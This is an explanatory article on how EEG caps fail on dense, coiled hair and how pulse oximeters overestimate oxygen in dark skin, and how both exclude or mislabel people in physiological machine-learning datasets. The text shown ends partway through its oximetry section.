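# How Measurement Hardware Excludes People from Physiological Machine Learning Datasets

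## How a body signal becomes training data

Physiological machine learning fits computer models to recordings of the body, such as brain voltages, pulse waves and blood oxygen readings. The sensors that make these recordings sit on hair or skin, and they don't work equally well on everyone. Dense, tightly coiled hair makes it harder for electrodes to reach the scalp. Pulse oximeters, the fingertip clips that estimate blood oxygen with light, tend to read too high in people with dark skin. A dataset can therefore lack some people and hold wrong values for others, and a model trained on it starts with both faults.

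Electroencephalography (EEG) records the small voltages that brain activity produces at the scalp. The participant wears a cap or net of electrodes, and gel or saline fills the gap between the skin and each electrode. EEG is very good at showing when something happens in the brain and poor at showing where, as Choy, Baker and Stavropoulos explain in *Systemic Racism in EEG Research* (2022). Psychologists use it to study attention and perception, and neurologists use it to diagnose epilepsy.

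Photoplethysmography (PPG) shines light into the skin and tracks the pulse from changes in how much light the blood absorbs. Fitbits and Apple Watches measure heart rate this way, according to NC State's *How a Failure to Understand Race Leads to Flawed Health Tech* (2023). Pulse oximeters use PPG at more than one wavelength to estimate the share of haemoglobin carrying oxygen. Hospital staff rely on this estimate, called SpO2, when they decide who needs extra oxygen.

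### One volunteer, from advert to test set

Suppose a student with tightly coiled hair and dark brown skin wants to join a sleep study. The researchers will record EEG and SpO2 overnight, hoping to train a model that detects periods of low oxygen from the EEG alone. A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training program tunes until the outputs match known answers.

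A volunteer may be turned away at eligibility screening because of her hair. Cruse, Razaie and colleagues (2026), in *Inclusive electroencephalography practices for Black and Muslim participation*, reviewed the EEG studies in the participant database at their own university, Birmingham in the UK. Of 76 studies, 42 (55%) listed hair texture as a reason for exclusion, with wording such as "No afro/thick hair". Other universities may do better or worse. A rejection can also put people off later studies. One student in the team's survey had stopped signing up after a single refusal. About half of the White students surveyed had taken part in EEG research, compared with 5 of the 24 Black students.

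If she does get in, a technician has to fit the sensors. The oximeter clips on in seconds. The cap is harder to fit because its electrodes need to touch the scalp, and whether they can depends a good deal on her hairstyle that day. Simmons, Abdurokhmonova and colleagues point out in *Developing Best Practices for Inclusion in fNIRS Research* (2026) that braids, twists and locs can take a full day or more to put in and cost several hundred dollars, and that people then keep them for weeks or months. Undoing them for a lab is a lot to ask. A woman who wears a hijab may also have to decline if a man will be fitting the cap or might walk into the room.

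During the recording, poor electrode contact adds noise to the EEG, and some channels may be unusable. The oximeter shows a steady number all night and gives no sign if that number is wrong.

The next step is the quality filter, a rule that discards a recording, channel or time segment as too noisy. The filter responds to noise whatever its cause, so it can discard a night of EEG recorded through thick hair just as it would a night recorded with a broken wire. Readers of the resulting paper may never learn of the exclusion. *Demographic reporting and phenotypic exclusion in fNIRS* (Kwasa, Peterson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 177 papers that used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which infers brain activity from light sent through the scalp. Only 69 reported whether they had excluded anyone, and 8 of those mentioned hair. Her SpO2 trace passes the filter because an inaccurate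 reading can still have little noise.

Then the researchers label each half-minute of sleep. A label is the value the model learns to predict, and in this study it is "low oxygen" whenever SpO2 is under 90%. If the oximeter reads three points too high on this student, a true saturation of 88% appears as 91%, and that half-minute gets the label "normal".

Last, the researchers split the participants into a training set, from which the model learns, and a smaller held-out test set, which they use only to estimate how well the finished model will do on new people. If the student dropped out of the dataset earlier, she is in neither set, and even a high test score doesn't show how well the model works for people like her. If she is in the test set with wrong labels, the model can score well by reproducing the oximeter's mistake.

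Losses after recruitment lower what statisticians would call the inclusion probability, the chance that a recruited person's data reach the final dataset. This probability doesn't account for people who read "No afro/thick hair" in the advert and close the page, because they never count as recruited.

### Absent from the data, or present and misread

The student's EEG and her oximeter reading went wrong in different ways, which discussions of "biased devices" often conflate. Sensor-driven exclusion is the loss of people from a dataset because a measuring device, or a belief about it, makes them hard to record. Differential measurement error is error whose size or direction differs between groups who are all in the data. The problem with EEG and hair is mostly exclusion, while the problem with pulse oximetry and skin is mostly differential error. *A survey of skin tone assessment in prospective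 research* (Weir, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of patient records that found undetected low oxygen in 17% of Black patients and 6.2% of white patients, all of whom had readings on file.

Exclusion and differential error need different evidence. To show exclusion, a researcher has to count people at each stage and record their hair type before anyone is dropped. The finished dataset is nearly useless for this because the missing people have no rows in it. Showing differential error requires a second, better measurement of the same people at the same moment. For oximetry, that measurement is SaO2, the oxygen saturation of an arterial blood sample.

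Missing people and misread records also need different remedies. Better electrodes, technicians who know how to part and braid hair, and adverts that don't turn people away bring missing people into EEG data. Recruiting more dark-skinned volunteers into the sleep study would produce more misread records without making its oximeter more accurate. The fix has to come from the device, its calibration or a later correction.

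Still, exclusion and misreading can overlap. Some EEG recordings with poor electrode contact pass screening, and Cruse and colleagues warn that the difference in signal quality can then be mistaken for a racial difference in brain activity. Exclusion at one stage can also cause misreading at another. Manufacturers calibrate oximeters against direct measurements of arterial blood, and *Equity-Driven Sensing System for Measuring Skin Tone–Calibrated Peripheral Blood Oxygen Saturation (OptoBeat)* raises the possibility that a lack of darker-skinned participants in calibration left devices tuned to lighter skin. With fNIRS, both problems can affect the same person, since hair blocks light, and melanin, the main pigment in skin, absorbs some of the light that gets through.

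### Why phenotype is not race

Light and electrodes interact only with a person's phenotype, meaning physical traits such as the curl of their hair or the amount of pigment in their skin. Race is a social category that people assign to themselves and each other, based partly on such traits and partly on culture, region and history.

Race only loosely predicts skin color and hair curl. *Comparison of methods for characterizing skin pigment diversity in research cohorts* (Lipnick, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the skin of adults in San Francisco on a scale where lower values mean darker skin. In the study's 2025 preprint, Black participants had a median of about −32° and ranged from −76° to 39°, while White participants had a median of about 36° and ranged from −32° to 59°. Each group's range therefore extended to about the other group's median. Hair curl also overlaps. *Geometric classification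 of scalp hair for valid drug testing* (Mkentane, Van Wyk and colleagues, 2017) sorted hair into eight groups by curl and found White volunteers' hair in groups I to VI and African hair in groups V to VIII.

An analysis that uses race as a stand-in for pigment therefore puts light-skinned and dark-skinned people in both groups, which will tend to blur a real effect of pigment. It may also attribute to pigment an effect that has another cause, such as differences in care. But dropping race from the record would be a mistake too. The student in the sleep study could be left out because of a researcher's assumptions about Black participants, or because earlier treatment had taught her not to apply, and a colour meter would detect neither cause. Weir, Dempsey and colleagues recommend balancing datasets on skin tone and race separately, which seems right.

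Race is often the only available proxy for skin tone, because clinics seldom record skin tone itself. Even research specifically on oximeters has relied on race. *Skin Pigmentation Influence on Pulse Oximetry Accuracy*, a review of 37 studies, found 11 that classified participants by ancestry and only one that measured pigment with a reflectance spectrophotometer, which measures how much light the skin reflects.

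### How researchers record skin tone

Researchers commonly classify skin tone by self-reported race, the Fitzpatrick scale, the Monk scale or the individual typology angle (ITA), but these methods don't agree. When Lipnick and colleagues applied all four to one cohort of 789 people, mostly intensive care patients, the share who counted as "dark" depended heavily on the rule used.

| Rule for counting someone as "dark" | Share of the cohort |
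|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick V or VI, by eye against a colour chart | 26% |
| Race given as Black or African American | 23% |
| Monk scale, darkest three of ten shades | 16% |
| ITA below −30° | 14% |
| ITA below −50° | 7% |

The Fitzpatrick scale was created in 1975 to choose starting doses of ultraviolet light for white patients with psoriasis. Vasudevan, Vogt and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Melanometry for objective evaluation of skin pigmentation in pulse oximetry studies* as a questionnaire about reactions to the sun that took no account of skin colour. Types V and VI, for brown and black skin, were added later. Weir, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, used the scale roughly as its inventors intended. They asked 64 patients how they would burn and tan after an hour outdoors without sunscreen, and dermatologists sorted the answers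 from type I (always burns) to type VI (never burns). These types matched measured skin colour less closely than either of the two colour-matching scales in the study. Many researchers skip the questionnaire and judge by eye, or use a colour chart as Lipnick's team did, so "Fitzpatrick V" can mean different things in different papers. Only 51% of the people Lipnick's team placed in types V and VI using the chart had an ITA below −30°.

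The sociologist Ellis Monk developed the ten-shade Monk scale with Google for labelling people and images. It measures colour as a person perceives it. Two raters in the dermatology clinic agreed well, with a weighted kappa of 0.75, where 1 means perfect agreement. But they shared one cultural setting, and other studies have found that ratings shift with the rater's region and with the race of both rater and subject. Lighting also affects ratings. The same rater placed patients 0.7 of a shade lighter from white-light photographs than in person.

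The choice of skin-tone scale can affect whether a model looks fair. Weir, Li and colleagues ran a melanoma classifier, which scores images of skin lesions for cancer risk, on 587 images of lesions that doctors had judged harmless. The scores differed more between distant Monk shades than between distant Fitzpatrick types, and those for Monk shades 8 and 9 differed from the rest. Only 38 of the images were of those two shades, so this is weak evidence at most.

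ITA comes from an instrument that reads the skin's lightness, L*, from 0 (black) to 100 (white), and its position between blue and yellow, b*. The formula is

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

Skin with an L* of 65 and a b* of 15 has an angle of 45°, which counts as light. If L* is 35 instead, the angle is −45°, which counts as dark. The usual bands are very light (above 55°), light (41° to 55°), intermediate (28° to 41°), tan (10° to 28°), brown (−30° to 10°) and dark (below −30°).

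These bands divide light skin much more finely than dark skin. The original bands were based on more than 35,000 measurements, all on people of European ancestry. In the San Francisco cohort, the single "dark" band stretched from −30° to −76°, and Lipnick and colleagues propose a separate "very dark" band below −50°. A person's band can also depend on where the skin is measured. In the same cohort, 13.6% of people fell below −30° at the forehead, 5.1% at the inner upper arm and 0.7% on the palm side of the finger.

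Instruments also disagree with each other. In *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026) measured the foreheads of 52 people with two commercial devices. Each device's repeat readings were almost identical, but one device's ITA values averaged about 36° lower than the other's. That device put 9 of the 52 people below −50°, while the other put 2 there. One participant who reported the lightest Fitzpatrick type got a reading in the dark band. ITA is probably still the best of the four for studying how light behaves in skin, because it measures the skin itself. But an ITA value is hard to interpret unless the device and body site are reported with it.

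### How researchers record hair

Hair has no equivalent of ITA in common use. The stylist Andre Walker created the best-known system in the 1990s to market hair products. Type 1 is straight, Type 2 wavy, Type 3 curly and Type 4 coily or kinky, and letters show how tight the pattern is. Simmons and colleagues report that most Black people have Type 3 or Type 4 hair. They use the Walker system with their participants because it is simple and Black participants tend to know it already.

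It leaves out a lot that matters for electrode use. In *Classification of High Curl Pattern Hair*, Callender, Burgess and colleagues (2026) list complaints that the system ignores density and porosity and overlooks that one person can have several hair types. One of the 19 volunteers in Simmons's study had both 3b and 4c hair. Callender's team views a L'Oréal system more favorably. It sorts hair into eight types using measurements such as curve diameter and the number of waves. However, their review had L'Oréal funding, and Mkentane's group found that the eight-type version could not reliably separate the curlier types. Asking people to describe their own hair isn't a safe substitute. In *High-throughput phenotyping methods for quantifying hair fiber morphology*, Lasisi, Zaidi and colleagues (2021) compared self-descriptions with measured curvature in 140 people of mixed European and African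 ancestry and found that people used "wavy" and "curly" inconsistently.

For EEG, hairstyle on the day may matter as much as hair type. Cornrows can leave clear lines of scalp between them, but the same Type 4 hair worn as a full afro probably won't let a standard cap make contact with the scalp. Cruse and colleagues' main objection to the adverts at their university is that style changes while texture lasts, so a rule against "afro hair" turns away people the equipment could have recorded.

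## EEG electrodes and hair

EEG studies include few Black people, and researchers disagree about how much the equipment is to blame. Electrode caps can fit badly over dense, coiled hair, and some labs discard the noisy recordings that result. But several teams have collected data from Black participants that was as good as data from other participants, sometimes with only small changes to the usual procedure. If these results hold widely, many labs are turning people away over a problem they could have handled, and better electrodes alone won't get those people included.

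### How a cap loses contact

A research cap is a stretchy hood that holds each electrode at a standard position on the head. The metal usually doesn't touch the skin, and the signal crosses the gap through gel or salt water. This works well when the gap is small and the hair lies flat.

Dense, coiled hair widens the gap between electrode and scalp. Adams, Scott and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fostering inclusion in EEG measures of pediatric brain activity* that many systems used with children leave only a centimetre or two for hair under the electrode. Tight coils also push back against the cap. Etienne, Laroia and colleagues (2020) report in *Novel Electrodes for Reliable EEG Recordings on Coarse and Curly Hair* that a cap stretched over a lot of hair may make almost no contact with the scalp. Because the cap's fabric joins the electrodes, a thick braid under one can also lift its neighbours.

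The gel then has further to travel, and some of it stays in the hair. Technicians check whether it has reached the skin by measuring impedance, the resistance to alternating current between electrode and scalp. High impedance means poor contact. Etienne's team gives 10 to 50 kΩ (thousands of ohms) as the traditional target. When they pasted standard gold electrodes one by one onto unbraided Type 4 hair, the highest average reading was 4.54 MΩ (millions of ohms), about 90 times the top of that range.

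A reading like that shrinks the signal less than one might expect. The contact and the amplifier divide the voltage between them in proportion to their impedances:

recorded voltage = scalp voltage × Z_amplifier / (Z_amplifier + Z_contact)

Modern amplifiers have an impedance of about 500 MΩ, so with a contact of 4.54 MΩ they still receive 99% of the voltage. Noise is the bigger problem, because a poor contact picks up more interference from mains wiring and its voltage jumps when the person moves. An electrode with no path through the hair records only noise. Still, the small voltage loss suggests that an impedance above the traditional target isn't enough reason to give up on a recording. *Systemic Racism in EEG Research* warns that strict impedance limits disproportionately affect Black participants.

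Electrode contact can also get worse during the session. Labs typically tell people of African descent to wash and straighten their hair beforehand and to avoid hair products. But Etienne and colleagues explain that straightened Type 4 hair shrinks back into coils when it is exposed to humidity, sweat or the electrode gel. The technician then has to press the electrodes down harder or reapply them.

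Adding gel to fill a dry gap can cause bridging, in which gel from one electrode spreads to the gel of the next and the two record nearly the same voltage. EEG depends on differences in voltage between places on the head, so bridging erases local detail. Sarah Haigh, a psychologist at the University of Nevada, Reno, runs a lab that studies vision, and hair is densest over the visual cortex at the back of the head. She wrote to Etienne's team that her lab would add gel, collect what data it could, and later reject the occasional recording with too many noisy channels. Those recordings often turned out to come from people with coarse, curly hair, so the lab had, in her words, "accidentally biased our own study."

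Bridging also occurs in hair that isn't coiled. *Systemic Racism in EEG Research* describes an experiment with closely spaced electrodes in which women had more bridged pairs than men. The men's hair was mostly straight and 3 to 8 cm long, while the women's was longer and included denser and curlier textures. The amount of hair may therefore matter as much as its curl.

Very little evidence supports the idea that salt water works poorly on African hair because the hair absorbs less liquid. This explanation circulates in the literature, and *Systemic Racism in EEG Research* suggests it, but Cruse and colleagues traced the claim to its source and found that the measurements came from one individual.

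### Turned away before or during the session

Many people's hairstyles keep them out of EEG studies before any gel is applied. *Systemic Racism in EEG Research* reports that labs often ask volunteers whether they have braids or cornrows and whether they would take them out. Those who decline often can't take part. One student in Cruse's survey had read adverts saying "you must not have cornrows". Another had stopped applying because they expected to be rejected for their braids.

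Other labs treat cornrows as good preparation. The Black students who worked with Cruse's team had great success with cornrows running outward from the middle of the head. Advice can conflict even within one document. The Society for Psychophysiological Research (SPR, 2025), in its guidance on hair types, suggests cornrows or a tight low bun for people with tight, dense curls, but tells people who already wear a protective style (braids, twists or similar styles that shield the hair from breakage) to remove it and make a low bun. A volunteer with neat cornrows could reasonably think they should undo them.

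Some sessions end during fitting, before any EEG is recorded. Cruse's team and its student partners wrote a template recruitment advert warning that researchers may, in rare cases, have to stop because the electrodes won't sit close enough to the scalp. Participants would still be paid for their time up to that point. Unless the lab logs these sessions, nobody can later tell whether another half hour of fitting would have been enough.

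Brown's master's thesis at Purdue University, *Assessing Field Standard Practices for Incorporating Black Individuals in EEG Research*, surveyed the heads of nine EEG labs. Eight reported extra difficulties with Black participants, and all eight had excluded a Black participant or left the person's data unused. Many of the labs hadn't changed their procedures for Black participants. Nine labs are too few to say how common these problems are, and the lab heads' answers can't show whether the discarded recordings were unusable.

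Technicians may not know what else to try. Louis, Webster and colleagues (2022), in *Hair me out*, read the operating manuals for three popular EEG systems, ActiveTwo, NeuroScan and Brain Products. The manuals contained no instructions for thick, curly hair and no mention of different textures or styles. Every picture of the set-up showed someone with straight hair. Brain Products has also published a page of advice, *Inclusivity in EEG Research*, by consultants at two affiliated companies. It acknowledges that Black participants with thick natural hair are disproportionately missing from studies.

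The missing training also affects how staff talk to participants. A technician who knows only one technique may easily call the hair "difficult" when that technique doesn't work. Louis and colleagues ask staff to explain the limits of the equipment instead, which is more accurate and may make participants more willing to come back.

### How few Black participants there are

The figures people quote on this subject are weaker evidence than they appear. *Systemic Racism in EEG Research* found that only 5 of 81 articles explicitly reported having Black American participants. But the search terms included phrases such as "racial minority", and the paper describes the search as a proof of concept that was neither systematic nor comprehensive. The other 76 studies may have included Black participants but not reported race. Even in the five, it was unclear whether the Black participants' data were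 included in the final analysis.

*Generalizability of developmental EEG* (Morales, Oh and colleagues, 2025), a much larger review, covers studies of children in 700 articles published in six journals between 2011 and 2023. Only 182 articles (26%) gave usable figures on race or ethnicity. Those studies had 2,607 Black participants, 8.66% of the total. The median share across studies was 9.25%. The mean was higher, at 14.10%, probably because a few studies had mostly Black samples.

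Later papers have oversimplified these results. *Inclusive mobile brain-body imaging achieves equivalent EEG data quality across racial groups* (Fakorede, Liao and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 700 articles as finding that EEG samples are 78% White. That figure is the median White share across the 182 studies with usable data, all of which involved children. When participants are pooled across studies, the White share falls to 55% because of one large study of Asian participants. Actual samples may be less diverse than either figure suggests, since Morales and colleagues suspect that teams with less diverse samples are less likely to report race.

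A team that included Oregon State University researchers examined 1,489 psychophysiology articles published in three journals during three periods between 1997 and 2020. According to the university, 282 articles gave demographic data, and the highest median share of Black participants for any journal and period was 13.6%, which is close to the Black share of the US population. The review also included studies that measured sweat on the skin without placing sensors in participants' hair.

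We can't tell from these reviews how much of the shortage comes from hair. In Morales's review, 10% of the studies came from Germany and 38% from the US, so some samples had few Black children because few lived nearby. Families may also have trouble getting to a university lab, or have good reasons to distrust one. A better test would compare EEG studies with questionnaire or reaction-time studies that recruited from the same pool. If Black students signed up for the questionnaire studies but were missing from the EEG studies, hair would be a likely cause.

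### Do recordings from Black participants come out worse?

In *The effect of hair type and texture on electroencephalography*, Lees, Ram and colleagues (2024) recorded EEG from 213 people aged 17 to 19. They scored hair texture against a visual scale, estimated hair volume from the amount of gel each cap needed, and checked data quality at several stages of processing. Hair volume was associated with small but systematic differences in signal quality and in the size of the brain responses.

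This is differential measurement error, the kind that a researcher could mistake for a real difference between racial groups. Lees's team dealt with it by adding gel volume to the analysis as a covariate, a variable whose influence the statistical model estimates and removes. In its simplest form, such a model is

response = a + b × group + c × gel volume + error

where b is the difference between groups that remains among people who needed the same amount of gel. With gel volume in the model, the group differences shrank significantly, and in most cases they disappeared.

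Adjusting for gel volume is easy, since a lab only has to record how much gel it used. But gel volume depends partly on the technician's habits. If nearly everyone in one group needs a lot of gel and nearly everyone in the other needs little, the model can't separate the effect of group from the effect of gel volume. A covariate also can't recover data from an electrode that never touched the scalp or from a person the lab sent home.

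In *Mind the Cap*, Lewendon, Özdemir and colleagues (2026) compared EEG data quality by race and gender, and found that Black participants did no worse on any of five measures, with either dry or wet electrodes. They recorded 30 Black and 30 White people at a university in the United Arab Emirates with dry electrodes, which need no gel, and reanalysed another team's wet-electrode recordings of 27 Black and 26 White people. For each person, they measured the number of bad electrodes, the number of discarded stretches of data, the variability of the signal at baseline, how well software could separate brain activity from sources such as blinks, and the standardized measurement error, which estimates how far noise may have shifted the person's average brain response.

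The experimenters' notes from the dry recordings suggest that caps were harder to fit on Black participants, but this difficulty didn't show up in the data. Women, however, had poorer data than men on some metrics in both systems. Longer hair could explain this, although a comparison by gender can't establish that. Labs don't usually respond to such a gap by excluding women in their recruitment adverts.

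*Open Communication Can Lead to Equivalent EEG Data Quality for Black Women* (2026) tested recent advice on recruitment and preparation. Researchers showed photographs of scenes and faces to Black women, White women and a third group that included neither. They made only minor changes to how they recruited people and placed the cap, and they didn't have to exclude any Black participant's data. The Black women's signal quality was equal to or better than that of the other groups, and the main brain responses to emotional scenes looked similar across groups. Very short men's haircuts can't explain the Black group's good signal quality, since it consisted of women.

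In *Design and Test Novel EEG Electrode Attachments for Type 4 Afro-textured Hairstyles*, Broor, Ogunniyi and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG from 17 adults with Type 4 hair, using both a conventional cap with 16 electrodes and a system of 16 electrodes on 3D-printed attachments that grip the hair. Each participant rested and walked with both systems in one visit. Of the cap electrodes, 20% failed to connect to the scalp, or about three per person, compared with 0.1% of the hair-anchored electrodes. The cap also needed more gel, had higher impedance that rose further during the trials, and gave a worse signal.

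### Why the results differ

The two teams disagree partly because they compared different things. Broor and colleagues tested two systems on the same participants, none of whom had straight hair, so they can't say how much worse the cap does on Type 4 hair than on other hair. The cap would presumably lose some electrodes on a walking person with straight hair too. Lewendon and colleagues tested one system on two racial groups, but race is only a rough guide to hair. They count a Black man with a close crop and a Black woman with a full afro the same, though only her hair is likely to make the electrodes hard to place.

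Hairstyle probably explains much of the rest. Broor's team wanted to avoid asking people to restyle their hair, so it built attachments for loose natural hair, for cornrows and braids, and for twists and small locs. These hairstyles made the test difficult for the conventional cap. In the study of Black women, by contrast, the researchers had adjusted their recruitment and placement procedures in advance, which made the test easier for the caps.

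Fitting EEG nets over some hairstyles also takes time and labour. Hudac, Wallace and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic cognitive inhibition in the context of frustration*, describe recording EEG from teenage athletes with a range of hairstyles. Two researchers put on each net, one standing behind the athlete to pull it down at the back. Two or three then worked on the electrodes at once while another watched the impedance readings and called out which electrodes still needed water. For tall or wide hairstyles, they often chose a larger net, up to the manufacturer's largest. They drew loose braids through the webbing one at a time, and for cornrows they shifted the whole net until as many rows of electrodes as possible fell between the braids. A student working alone in a one-hour slot can't do all this, and may conclude that the equipment doesn't work on such hair.

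Any comparison of people who have already been recorded, including both halves of *Mind the Cap*, can overlook those who were turned away. Suppose 50 Black students answer an advert, and the lab turns away 20 with afros or thick braids and records the other 30, whose hair lies flat. The data from those 30 may be as good as the White students' data, even though the lab excluded 40% of the Black volunteers. The comparison would also miss students like the one in Cruse's survey who had stopped applying.

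Small samples can also miss a modest difference. With 30 people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, but a much lower chance of detecting a small one. Lees and colleagues studied 213 people and found differences they call small, so their result and Lewendon's can both be right. Lewendon's team did find a difference between women and men, which suggests that any average effect of race in those samples was smaller than the effect of gender.

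The studies suggest that some people are excluded because EEG caps don't work on their hair, and others because researchers assume the caps won't work. An ordinary cap fails on some heads, particularly if the hair is bulky and unprepared. These failures don't justify an advert that rules out a hair texture altogether, because many people with that texture give good data when the lab puts in more work. Researchers' assumptions seem to exclude more people than the hardware requires, but nobody has measured the proportions. To measure them, a lab would have to accept volunteers in any hairstyle, include people with straight hair, and record preparation time, failed electrodes and everyone who declined or went home. It would also need an agreed standard for a usable recording, and SPR says that acceptable values for signal quality across hair types remain unclear.

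### Preparing the hair or changing the electrode

Adams and colleagues write that most research with children has asked families to style the hair in a particular way rather than adapting the cap to the hair. For tight, dense curls, SPR advises participants to stretch the hair before the visit with several two-strand twists, then undo them on the day and make a low bun or cornrows. *Implementation of mobile EEG for resting-state and visual evoked potentials*, a study in rural Ethiopia, used dry electrodes and asked mothers to put their children's hair in low braids. It began recording only once the software rated 26 channels as good. Cornrows were already common among the two-year-olds there, so the request may have been easier to meet than it would be for an adult who has just paid for box braids.

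This kind of preparation moves work from the lab to the participant. Louis and colleagues suggest paying people for the extra time, booking sessions between hair appointments, or hiring a hairdresser to restore the style afterwards. Cruse's team considered having a braider in the lab, but noted that some people won't want a researcher handling their hair. The team prefers to tell volunteers which styles work and invite them back when they next wear one. That costs almost nothing, but a study with a short recruitment window may end before then.

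Even a hairstyle that suits EEG can get in the way, because a braid can't move at the point where it meets the scalp, and a standard electrode position may fall there. The technician can shift the electrode, which makes the recording harder to compare with others, or accept a bad channel. Etienne and colleagues avoided this problem by braiding the hair into "straight backs", cornrows that run from front to back, with partings at the standard positions. The braiding took about ten minutes. They then built an electrode into a clip, similar to a barrette, that braces against the braids on either side and presses the electrode onto the exposed skin. They named it Sevo, after the Haitian Creole word for "brain".

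They tried it on eight African American participants aged 18 to 24 with Type 4 hair. Each had one half of the head braided and the other half left loose. The team measured impedance every five minutes for 40 minutes, at two frequencies. These were the highest average readings:

| Electrode and hair | At 30 Hz | At 1,000 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Standard gold cup, unbraided | 4.54 MΩ | 615 kΩ |
| Standard gold cup, cornrows | 2.37 MΩ | 503 kΩ |
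| Sevo clip, cornrows | 239 kΩ | 22.6 kΩ |

Braiding alone roughly halved the impedance at 30 Hz, which is within the range of brain rhythms, and the clip cut it by another factor of ten. But 239 kΩ is still well above the traditional target. The team measured only impedance and left to later work the question of whether brain rhythms came through more clearly. Broor's attachments use a similar idea and have better evidence, since that team also recorded brain signals and tested hairstyles other than cornrows. Participants found the attachments about as comfortable as the cap. However, both teams were testing their own inventions, and neither had more than 17 participants.

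Longer electrodes are a simpler change because they require no braiding or new technique. The electrodes in some infant nets sit on small plastic pedestals, which may be too short to reach through thick hair. Morales and colleagues report that one research group worked with the manufacturer of a widely used net to lengthen the pedestals, and got better contact and better data from South African infants with curly or tightly coiled hair. However, replacing equipment is expensive because a lab needs several sizes of cap or net, and each costs around $3,000 to $4,000 according to the same review.

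Dry brush electrodes have flexible prongs that push between the hairs, so they don't depend on gel. *Systemic Racism in EEG Research* describes two earlier experiments with dry electrodes that had discouraging results. In one, their impedance was at least 50 times that of wet electrodes. In the other, they needed about five times as many trials to match the statistical power of a wet system, and set-up was slow on very thick hair.

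Fakorede and colleagues got better results with brushes. They recruited 17 people from underrepresented groups and matched each with a White participant of the same sex and similar age. Everyone listened for rare tones in a stream of frequent ones, once sitting and once standing. The team discarded 9.88% of the trials from the underrepresented group and 8.29% of those from the White group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the discarded trials were recorded while people were standing. But only nine of the 17 had the textured hair that causes problems for electrodes, and six were Asian participants with straight hair.

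The team went further than most by testing for equivalence. An ordinary test that finds no difference may just have had too few people. An equivalence test asks whether the data can rule out any difference larger than a chosen margin. The two groups' measurement errors passed in 16 of 18 comparisons, and in 15 of 18 when the team kept only the nine people with textured hair. The failures involved sounds that each person heard just five times per condition, which makes for very noisy averages. (The paper's results and discussion disagree about which three comparisons failed in the smaller group.)

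The equivalence margin was generous, however. For brain response size, it was 1.64 microvolts, while the White participants' average error for frequent tones, when seated, was only 0.60. The other group's error could have been three times as large and still passed the test. It was actually 0.74, so the measured gap was small, but "equivalent" implies a closer match than the test required.

Other parts of the study also made recording easier. It used only eight electrodes, nearly all along the midline of the head, and the team worked with participants in advance so that their braids left the midline bare. A Black researcher talked Black participants through the preparation and scheduled around hair appointments. Fakorede's team calls the styling guidance the most critical step in the procedure. The study had no conventional cap for comparison, so one can't tell how much the brushes added.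 The eight electrodes are enough to measure the brain response in this task, but they leave out the sides of the head, where the team says hair is often thickest.

If a lab puts specialised electrode clips on participants with coiled hair and a cap on everyone else, any difference between the two devices will look like a difference between the two groups. For this reason, Cruse and colleagues doubt that labs would run two systems in one experiment. Brushes and longer pedestals may have an advantage over clips, because a lab could use them on every participant.

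## Pulse oximeters and skin pigmentation

A pulse oximeter usually gives no warning when it misreads. It can show 94% when the patient's arterial oxygen saturation is 89%, and this happens more often to patients with dark skin. Most researchers now agree that oximeters overestimate oxygen levels more in these patients. The size of the error varies with the device, the patient's true oxygen level and the blood flow in the finger, and its physical cause is still partly in dispute. The average error differs by only about one percentage point between dark and light skin, but doctors act on thresholds, and near a threshold a one-point difference can multiply the number of cases they miss.

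### From two colours of light to a percentage

A typical fingertip oximeter uses two light-emitting diodes to shine red light at about 660 nanometres and infrared light at about 940 nanometres through the finger to a detector. Haemoglobin, the protein in blood that carries oxygen, absorbs much more red light and somewhat less infrared when it has no oxygen attached. As a patient's oxygen falls, their arterial blood therefore absorbs more red light relative to infrared.

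Skin, bone and the blood in the veins also absorb light, and the detector can't separate their share from that of the arteries. The engineer Takuo Aoyagi presented a way round this in Osaka in 1974, as Quaresima, Ferrari and Scholkmann recount in *Ninety years of pulse oximetry* (2024). Each heartbeat pushes a little more arterial blood into the finger, and the light reaching the detector dips. The size of the dip is the AC part of the signal, and the steady level is the DC part. An oximeter divides AC by DC for each colour, then divides the red result by the infrared one:

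R = (AC_red / DC_red) / (AC_infrared / DC_infrared)

If each heartbeat dims the red light by 1.6% and the infrared by 2.16%, R is 0.74.

Manufacturers need calibration to turn R into an oxygen saturation, because the simple law of light absorption ignores the way tissue scatters light. Healthy volunteers breathe air with reduced oxygen while researchers record R and draw arterial blood. The manufacturer then fits a curve to the pairs. *Heart-rate tuned comb filters for processing photoplethysmogram (PPG) signals in pulse oximetry* gives a common textbook version, which one component maker supplies as its standard model:

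SpO2 = 110 − 25R

An R of 0.74 gives a reading of 110 − 25 × 0.74, or 91.5%. If R falls to 0.68, the reading rises to 93%. An 8% drop in R is thus enough to move a patient's reading from below a 92% cut-off to above it.

The reading also depends on the choice of curve. *A comparative study of accuracy in major adaptive filters* uses both this formula and one from the chip maker Maxim. Maxim's formula converts the same two values of R to 92.6% and 94.6%. Commercial manufacturers keep their curves secret, so outside researchers can only test the finished device and infer what the curve does.

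### Why melanin should cancel out

Melanin sits in the epidermis, the outer layer of skin, which has no blood vessels and doesn't pulse. Suppose it lets through a fraction m of the light. The dip and the steady level then shrink by the same factor:

(m × AC) / (m × DC) = AC / DC

Dark skin makes the signal dimmer but should not change the ratio R. *Pulse oximeter bench tests under different simulated skin tones* gives this as the theoretical reason for using the ratio. This holds exactly if each light source emits a single wavelength, but LEDs emit a band of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly.

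In an invented example, half of the red LED's light has a shorter wavelength and half a longer one, and each heartbeat dims the shorter half by 2.0% and the longer half by 1.2%. If the skin passes both halves equally, the detector registers an average dip of 1.6%. If darker skin passes twice as much of the longer-wavelength light as of the shorter, the longer half counts double and the average dip falls to (2.0 + 2 × 1.2) / 3, or 1.47%. With the infrared dip unchanged at 2.16%, R falls from 0.74 to 0.68, and the reading for the same blood rises from 91.5% to 93%.

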